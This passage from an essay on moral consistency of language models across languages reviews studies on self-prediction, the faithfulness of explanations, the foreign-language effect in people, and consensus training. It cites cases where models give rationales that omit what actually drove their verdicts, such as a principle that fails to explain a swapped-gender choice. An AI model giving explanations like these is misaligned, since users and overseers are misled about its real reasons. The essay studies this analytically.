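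Models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), but that result pools the dilemmas with three unrelated tasks, such as predicting a word in one's own reply. The other models had no training on the target's behaviour, so they weren't equally informed. Different models' responses were more alike on the dilemmas than on the other tasks, which makes it harder to show that a model has information specific to itself.

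*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify what influences them. The researchers built an automated system that finds surprising behaviour, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. They then trained models on the results to predict which edits would matter. The training carried over to Reddit moral dilemmas in which the user had added an opinion, such as being "pretty sure" that the poster was not at fault. The models became better at predicting whether their verdict would change without the opinion, and their accuracy came close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations.

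In a separate experiment on general prompts, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This may be because both models are small, since Binder and colleagues also found that the weakest model they tested had almost no advantage in predicting itself. Still, the evidence for privileged access is strongest for simple features of short replies and weakest for what influenced a reply, which is what we would want a model to report about its moral verdicts.

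### What rationales leave out

Most users will see a model's rationale rather than a forecast. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged such explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. If an observer's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the gain is

(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% thus removes 30% of the observer's errors. Across 18 models and seven sets of questions, mostly about health and business but including the self-driving car dilemmas of the Moral Machine, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access, but the other model had not studied the first one's behaviour,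 so it may have lacked ordinary evidence rather than inside information.

Some explanations left out what had influenced the choice. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. The principle it cited can't explain the second choice, but a preference for sparing women can explain both. About 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five models that served as observers.

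Written reasoning has the same problem. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their system to models that reason before answering, they found that in many cases the visible reasoning didn't make the cause of the behaviour easy to predict. Some causes are so small that nobody would think to mention them. In one example, from a model that answers without reasoning first, a request for a light comedy produced a story of psychological decline because the request included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing the phrase to "I love being accepted" produced a comedy.

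### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have long found similar gaps in people. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why people act, and that observers who hear only a description of the situation tend to offer the same explanations. This is close to the test of privileged access, because if an observer can explain a person's choice as well as that person can, the person's explanation may not come from looking inward.

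Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found in 2006 that people's insight into their moral judgments depends on the principle involved. Participants judged harm by action more harshly than harm by omission, and generally cited this difference to justify their verdicts. They also judged harm used as a means to an end more harshly than harm that was only a foreseen side effect, but generally didn't cite that difference. A model might similarly be able to report how much it cares about loyalty but not how much evidence of wrongdoing it requires.

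People are sometimes right about their reasons. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which the weights people reported for a choice correlated with their actual weights at about 0.80, slightly higher than for the trained models. The shoppers gave a plausible reason for their choice of stockings without noticing the real one, so they weren't lying.

### One account for two sets of verdicts

Suppose a model reports in both English and Chinese that it judges people by the harm they do and how fairly they act, but its verdicts on parallel cases differ. An account based only on the facts of a case implies the same verdict in both languages, so whenever the verdict flips, the account must be wrong in one of them. If the flip rate is f, the account can match at most 1 − f/2 of the verdicts across the two languages. For Claude Sonnet 4, whose verdicts flipped on 15.6% of the Reddit dilemmas, the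 limit would be about 92%.

An account of someone's values doesn't have to cover random flips, but excess disagreement would mean the account leaves out something that affects the verdicts. The model might require more wrongdoing before it condemns someone in Chinese, or interpret the parents' demand differently. Language may also influence some values more than others, as Farid and colleagues' analysis of moral words suggests. To be complete, the account "I judge by harm and fairness" might need to add "but I give people more benefit of the doubt in Chinese."

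A model can give an incomplete account without being insincere. To be insincere, it would have to represent the language's influence in some way and still omit or deny it, and it may have no such representation. In an ordinary conversation, the case appears in only one language, so the model has no second verdict to compare with its own. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that the models in their study were hiding social bias. In questions about people's income, for instance, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed but not when sex or race did.

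A rationale may also be an attempt to justify the verdict rather than list its causes. If the parents' demand is unfair, that is a good reason to condemn it, even if the model would have excused it in Chinese. But the justification can mislead a user who treats it as a guide to the model's verdict in another language.

Insincerity would be more plausible if a model could forecast how its verdicts change with language but denied, when asked directly, that language affects them. Even then, the model might forecast well without being able to describe what it bases its forecasts on.

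### A forecast across languages

No published study seems to have asked models to predict their moral verdicts in another language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) uses a similar design for language skills. It asks models in English which languages they support, then tests them on tasks such as translation and writing stories. For moral verdicts, a researcher would show the model a case in English, ask what it would decide if the case were in Chinese, and compare that prediction with its verdict in a separate Chinese conversation. The question should also specify which language the model would reason in, because that can shift verdicts too.

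Suppose the model judges the same 200 cases in each language. It condemns someone in 100 of them in English and in 84 in Chinese. From English to Chinese, 24 verdicts change from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 8 change the other way, so 32 verdicts flip. The table compares four ways of forecasting the Chinese verdicts, with invented results for the two models.

| Forecast | Flips it predicts | Predicted flips that occur | Correct forecasts |
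|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not wrong" (the base rate) | 100 | 24 | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Always the same verdict as in English | 0 | 0 | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| The model's own forecast | 30 | 22 | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| Another model trained on the first model's verdicts | 30 | 14 | 166 of 200 (83%) |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of self-knowledge here, because a model that always predicts its English verdict would be right 84% of the time but miss every effect of language. In this example, the model predicts 22 of the 32 flips, with 8 false alarms. Choosing 30 cases at random would find about five flips. The other model finds 14, so the first model seems to have information about itself that the other couldn't learn from the same verdicts. If both had found 22, the forecasts would be just as useful to a user but would not be evidence of privileged access.

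With only 32 flips, the difference between 22 and 14 could be partly luck, so a real study would need more cases. It should also present each case in several wordings. If the model condemns the parents in 60% of the Chinese wordings, even a perfect forecaster would be right about a single verdict only 60% of the time. A fairer test would be to ask the forecaster for a percentage and measure how far it is from 60%.

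The researcher could then repeat the forecasts with the case shown in Chinese and the question still in English. If the model predicts the flips only from the Chinese text, it may be judging the case on the spot and reporting the result. If it also predicts them from the English text, it has some information about how language changes its verdicts, and the researcher could check whether it mentions this when it describes its principles.

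## Whether one principle can rightly give different verdicts in different languages

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his retired father asked him for a monthly share of his salary, and that he refused because he is saving for a flat. A model that condemns the refusal in Chinese but excuses it in English isn't necessarily inconsistent. The father may have spent his savings on his son's education because he expected support in return, and this might be more likely if the man writes in Chinese. If so, the principle that we shouldn't let down people who have relied on us could rightly give different verdicts in the two languages.

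### What a principle leaves open

No general principle decides this case by itself. Someone has to work out what counts as relying on a person and how much the son must give up. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that we often do this by specifying a norm, narrowing it with clauses about who must do what, when, how and for whom. "Don't let down people who have relied on you" might become "help your parents if they spent their savings on you because they expected that help". The narrower norm is more than a convenient excuse if it fits a person's other beliefs and she applies it to the next case too.

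A model can apply this narrower norm in both languages and still reach different verdicts, because there is reason to think the fathers' circumstances differ. But if it counts a father's expectations as a reason only when the case is written in Chinese, it is applying a different norm in each language under the same name.

Wittgenstein raised a deeper problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 but continues the series after 1,000 with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. We could describe him as following a different rule, such as adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. Giving him another rule for interpreting the first won't help, because he could misread that one as well. Wittgenstein answered that people show their grasp of a rule in how they go on from case to case, as part of a practice that distinguishes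 following the rule from breaking it.

A model learns from the practices of many language communities. If Chinese speakers apply their word for "fair" to some arrangements that English speakers would call unfair, a model that endorses fairness in both languages may be endorsing two slightly different principles. Each verdict could then be correct by the standard of its own language, but the model would not hold the same principle in both.

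R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that someone who judges an act wrong must also judge wrong every act that is like it in the relevant respects. This requirement, which he called universalizability, limits how far verdicts can vary. A universal principle can still be very detailed. It can mention fathers, savings and expectations, as long as it doesn't single out a particular individual. The son's refusal can therefore be wrong in one family and acceptable in another if the two fathers expected different things.

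Universalizability alone doesn't rule out the principle "refusals reported in Chinese are wrong", because that principle also applies to everyone. To rule it out, we also have to assume that the language of the report is morally irrelevant. This is hard to deny, since translating a man's diary wouldn't change what he did to his father.

### Two versions of the same case

The language of the message can still be evidence about what happened. To keep the example simple, suppose the refusal is wrong if the father relied on his son's support and acceptable if he didn't. Then

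P(refusal is wrong | text, language) = P(father relied on support | text, language).

If the message doesn't mention what the father expected, a model might estimate a 70% chance that he relied on support for a message in Chinese and a 20% chance for one in English. These figures are invented, but if they were accurate, the model would have good reason to lean towards condemning the son in Chinese and excusing him in English. Often it could do better by asking what the father expected, or by giving an answer that would be right in both languages, that the refusal was wrong if the father was counting on the money.

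In another version, the man adds that he wants the money for a boat, that the family lives in Toronto, and that his father has a full pension and never expected any support. The father now almost certainly didn't rely on support, whichever language the son writes in. If the model still judges the son more harshly in Chinese, the context view can't justify the difference.

A researcher could test a model by stating the father's expectations in some prompts and leaving them out of others. The invented numbers in the table show how often a model might condemn the son if it used language only as evidence about those expectations.

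| What the prompt states | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the father's expectations | 25% | 65% |
| The father relied on his son's support | 85% | 86% |
| The father never expected any support | 8% | 9% |

If a large gap remained in the bottom two rows, the language would be affecting the verdicts in some way besides indicating what the father expected. It might be changing the severity threshold, for example, or suggesting other facts the prompt left out.

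### Languages and unreliable institutions

Powdthavee's study of institutional experience comes close to this test. It builds on the idea that breaking a rule can be more defensible where the institution behind the rule has failed. If taxes pay for schools and hospitals, evading them is unfair to everyone who uses those services. If officials steal most of the revenue, evasion may be less wrong under the same principle of fairness. A model that associates a language with unreliable institutions might therefore judge rule-breaking less harshly in that language.

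His second study had 15 cases that named the institutional failure, 15 matching cases that left it out, and 9 cases about private matters. When the failure was left out, the models' ratings differed most between languages for cases about extortionate officials and whistleblowing. The models rated the rule-breaking in these cases less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, as the hypothesis predicts. But they were most permissive overall in Hindi, although Bengali had the lowest score on the corruption index. The ratings hardly differed between languages for two of the three cases about favouring relatives over better-qualified people, so the models don't seem to become more tolerant of every breach of the rules.

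Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages with more different institutions. When the cases left out the failure, the correlation was only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 0.52 when he excluded Chinese. When the cases named the failure, the correlation was −0.28. The difference between the correlations for the two kinds of case was statistically significant even with Chinese included, but that test treats the 36 language pairs as independent, although they come from only nine languages.

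The Chinese results don't fit the hypothesis. Ratings in Chinese were almost the same as in Danish, although these two languages had the most different institutions in the sample, and very different from ratings in Hindi, where the institutions were similar to those for Chinese. Powdthavee suggests that models express Western values in Chinese and that DeepSeek, the only Chinese model tested, may also moderate political content. Western values could explain both results, since a model that gives similar ratings in Chinese and Danish will also rate cases differently in Chinese and Hindi if its Danish and Hindi ratings differ.

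He attributes the smaller differences in the explicit cases to safety training. He argues that words such as "bribe" trigger the same cautious response in every language, which hides what the model has learned about local institutions. The context view offers a simpler explanation, that the language no longer adds information about whether the institution has failed once every version of a case states that it has. A researcher could compare these explanations by describing the failure in everyday words, such as a clerk who puts the permit fee in his own pocket. The differences between languages should stay small if the context view is right, but grow again if the safety-training explanation is right.

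### Comparing a model with national surveys

If language supplies local context, a model's judgments in each language might also be closer to those of the people who speak it. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers with those of respondents to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model answered 13 of the surveys' questions about whether an act is justifiable, ten times each in every language the surveys had used.

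To get a score for each country, the researchers weighted the model's average answers by the share of questionnaires in each language. The score for Switzerland, for example, was about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. The model's answers varied between languages, but related languages didn't consistently get similar answers. The model matched survey respondents most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries.

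Vicario and colleagues separated Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries from the rest. The model made the two groups' moral views look more alike than they are in the surveys. Within each group, it made countries look slightly less alike, unless they shared a language. The pattern depended on the kind of act.

| Kind of act | Questions | Survey respondents | GPT-4o mini |
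|---|---|---|---|
| Civic dishonesty | Tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Tolerance varies between countries | Condemns the acts in nearly every language, usually more harshly than people do |
| Personal life and bioethics | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much more accepting in Western countries | Answers cluster around the Western range |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Views vary widely in both groups | More accepting than people outside the West, with no consistent difference within it |
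| Political violence | One question | Low acceptance everywhere | More accepting, with large differences between languages |

Most of the convergence between the two groups comes from the results for personal life and bioethics. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter on these issues than people outside the West. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that its answers clustered around the Western range, which is more accepting.

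The answers about political violence are the clearest evidence against the context view. Few people in any country thought it justifiable, so local opinion can't explain why the model was much more accepting of it in some languages than in others. But this is a single question, and the model may have interpreted political violence as throwing eggs at a politician in one language and as assassination in another.

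The design also made a close match impossible for some countries. The same Spanish answers from the model represented Argentina, Chile and Mexico, because everyone surveyed there used Spanish. Kenya's score was based 86% on the model's English answers, which also represented Britain. A poor match for Kenya can't show that the model failed to infer Kenyan norms from the language, because a question in English doesn't indicate that the user is Kenyan.

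A more direct test would be whether a model's answers in the local language are closer to local opinion than its answers in English. Vicario and colleagues don't report this comparison. In Haslett and colleagues' study, using the respondents' language barely brought the models' answers closer to the respondents' own, and Farid and colleagues found little sign that verdicts in six languages followed the values of local annotators. Changing the language seems to move models only slightly towards the views of its speakers. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, though, and newer ones may have learned more about local norms.

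Matching public opinion more closely wouldn't necessarily make a model's verdicts better. Local expectations can affect whether an act insults or harms someone, but an act doesn't become acceptable just because most local people approve of it. If 80% of a community sees nothing wrong with humiliating a recovering addict, a model can correctly describe that opinion and still condemn the humiliation.

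### People who judge in a foreign language

People's moral judgments can also depend on language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. In one experiment, with 317 people in four countries, 20% said yes in their native language and 33% in a foreign one. In a second, with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%.

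The second experiment also tested whether the cause was culture, either Spanish or English, or the use of a foreign language. The table shows how many people said they would push the man.

| | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

Each group was more willing to push the man in its foreign language. If Spanish made people think of the common good, both groups should have been more willing in Spanish. Careless answers don't explain the difference either. In both languages, about 80% chose to pull a switch to save the five, whereas random answers in the foreign language would have moved that figure towards 50%.

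Later research found a smaller and less reliable effect. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments in which native German speakers read dilemmas in German or English. Neither experiment found an overall effect. In the first, with 64 people, 4% of those who read the footbridge dilemma in English approved of pushing the man, compared with 17% of those who read it in German. In the second, the figures were 24% in English and 19% in German. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper lists seven other studies that also failed, at least in part, to find the effect.

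Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that using a foreign language has a small effect on moral judgments. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 9,672 people and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations towards saving the larger number. The shift was 0.32 in dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as the footbridge dilemma, and there was no reliable effect in less personal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the effect as very small even in personal dilemmas.

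These analyses differ on who is most affected. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found a weaker effect in people who knew the foreign language better. Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that the similarity of the two languages mattered but proficiency didn't. Nadarevic and colleagues report that the effect in that analysis was 0.30 for dissimilar languages and only 0.06 for similar ones such as English and German. This could explain why they found no effect in their own experiments.

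Researchers also disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language dampens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found that weaker emotions didn't account for the change in judgment, and proposed that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language.

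Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues that the shift doesn't reflect better reasoning. Several studies that measured concern for moral rules and concern for outcomes separately found that people using a foreign language became less sensitive to both. Suppose the rule against killing starts with a strength of 10 and the five lives with a strength of 6, and a foreign language weakens both by 30%. They fall to 7 and 4.2, so the rule's lead shrinks from 4 to 2.8 and more people will choose to push the man, even though nobody cares more about saving lives than before. Dias Costa adds that "five is more than one" is easy to say in a foreign language, while explaining why we mustn't use a person as a means takes more vocabulary.

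### Whether a person who shifts has principles

If someone would push the man when asked in English but not when asked in Spanish, most of us wouldn't say she has no moral principles. She probably thinks both that killing is wrong and that more lives matter more than fewer, and the language affects which thought has more force. She might also be unaware of this until somebody points it out.

The experiments don't show how many people would change their answer between languages, because Costa and colleagues tested each participant in only one. If a foreign language never made anyone less willing to push the man, the rise from 18% to 44% would mean that 26% of people change their answer.

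The human effect depends on which language is foreign, and it is unclear what would count as a foreign language for a model. English could be called the native language of a model that learned mostly from English text. But people who learned two languages early may show no effect. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no difference when 52 students who had grown up with Catalan and Spanish judged dilemmas in both. A model that learned all its languages during pretraining may be more like these students than like someone who started English at school.

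The direction of the shifts doesn't clearly fit the pattern in bilingual people either. Li and colleagues found that Ernie, a Chinese model, became much more lenient when it reasoned in Chinese. If Ernie learned mostly from Chinese text and behaved like a bilingual person, we might expect it to be more lenient in English.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had judged in earlier studies to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. The models favoured rules in some scenarios and outcomes in others, so their answers don't show the general preference for outcomes that researchers often attribute to people using a foreign language. But we would have to compare a model's answers across languages to find out whether it has its own foreign-language effect.

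A bilingual person also remembers her earlier judgments. If she notices that she excused a friend in English and condemned someone else for the same thing in Spanish, she can decide which judgment to keep and try to apply it in both languages. A model usually starts each conversation with no record of the others. It could reconsider if a user showed it both verdicts, but this wouldn't normally change its answers to the next user, so the inconsistency can continue until the developer changes the model.

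### The case for uniform verdicts

Suppose a brother and sister both refuse to give their father money and ask the same model whether they were wrong. They give the same facts, but he writes in English and she writes in Chinese. If the model excuses him and condemns her, it treats her worse because of the language she typed in. She could reasonably complain even if each verdict is common where its language is spoken.

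Users can also exploit the difference. A man who wants approval for cutting off his father could ask in several languages and show his family only the most favourable answer.

According to Bui and colleagues, some medical researchers test models for bias by adding a patient's ethnicity or another demographic detail to a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on it. They count any change in the model's answer as bias. Researchers could test input language the same way in moral cases where the prompt supplies all the relevant facts.

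### The case for adaptation

A uniform verdict may be just one culture's verdict. If GPT-4o mini's answers about abortion and divorce are close to Western opinion in every language, further consistency training could make Western opinion the standard for everyone. Bui and colleagues describe an example from medicine, in which diet advice for Indian women lost points on a widely used health benchmark because it didn't match a list of fish sold in America.

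In a survey, 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States said whether a medical answer should be the same in every language or adapt to the culture associated with the language. Of the anthropologists, 81% chose adaptation. Among language-technology researchers, 61% preferred consistency, as did 54% of medical professionals. The medical professionals differed by country, and 57% of those in the United States chose adaptation, compared with 35% in Germany.

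The survey linked culture to the language of the question, though the two can differ. A doctor may want advice to reflect the health system where a patient lives but think it shouldn't matter whether she asks in Spanish or English. The survey offered no option for this view. It also didn't ask patients or test which kind of answer helps them more.

Bui and colleagues put the same question to 11 language models, telling them to answer as members of these professions. In English, the models chose consistency across languages 80% of the time as language-technology researchers and 84% as medical professionals. In German, the figures fell to 67% and 69%, so how often they chose it depended on the language of the question.

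Many of the arguments on both sides are compatible if we distinguish the language of a message from the facts that language suggests. Equal treatment requires the same verdict for the brother and sister because their messages describe the same situation, but two families with different expectations can receive different verdicts. When a message leaves those expectations out, the model can ask about them or give a conditional answer. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much children owe their parents, so a developer who wants one verdict in every language has to decide whose view the model will express.

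### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* tests one way to do this, using questions about everyday culture rather than moral cases. The researchers ask a model each question in eight languages and treat the most common answer as the consensus if it appears in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it. They then train the model to prefer the consensus answer over a different one in all eight languages.

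To measure agreement, they use a version of the statistic kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often the answers in two languages match and P_e is how often they would match by chance. If answers match 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4. The table shows the effect of the training on three models, along with how often each chose an answer that fits a particular country when told to answer as someone from there.

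| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Fits the stated country before | Fits the stated country after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

Agreement improved in all three models but was still far from perfect. Llama had the largest losses, including 7.8 percentage points on a test of cultural knowledge about the countries in the training data. A gentler version of the training, which didn't rely on a single winning answer, recovered most of these losses.

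In moral cases, such training could remove unjustified differences, including many caused by small changes in wording. The brother and sister would be more likely to get the same verdict. But the consensus is only a vote among the model's own answers. If those answers excuse the son in five languages and condemn him in three, the training will teach the model to excuse him in all eight, even if the answers in the three languages included a reason missing from the others. Each language also has one vote, however many people speak it, and adding a few more languages could reverse the result.

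The training could also hide a problem without solving it. A model might learn to give the same verdicts on familiar disputes but still lack a principle that it applies to new ones. The researchers say it is unclear whether their method changes the internal representations that cause the inconsistency or only the resulting behaviour. After such training, a low flip rate on cases like those the model was trained on would be much weaker evidence that it applies its principles consistently.

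The researchers also warn that a developer could use the method to suppress legitimate cultural differences, and recommend using it only when the prompt makes clear which culture applies. For moral cases, a developer could use pairs that separate language from context. One pair would describe the same family in English and Chinese, and the training would reward matching verdicts. Another would describe two families in the same language, one whose father relied on his son's support and one whose father never expected any, and the training would reward different verdicts. The developer could then test what the model had learned on a different kind of obligation, such as a promise to a friend, and in languages the training didn't include.
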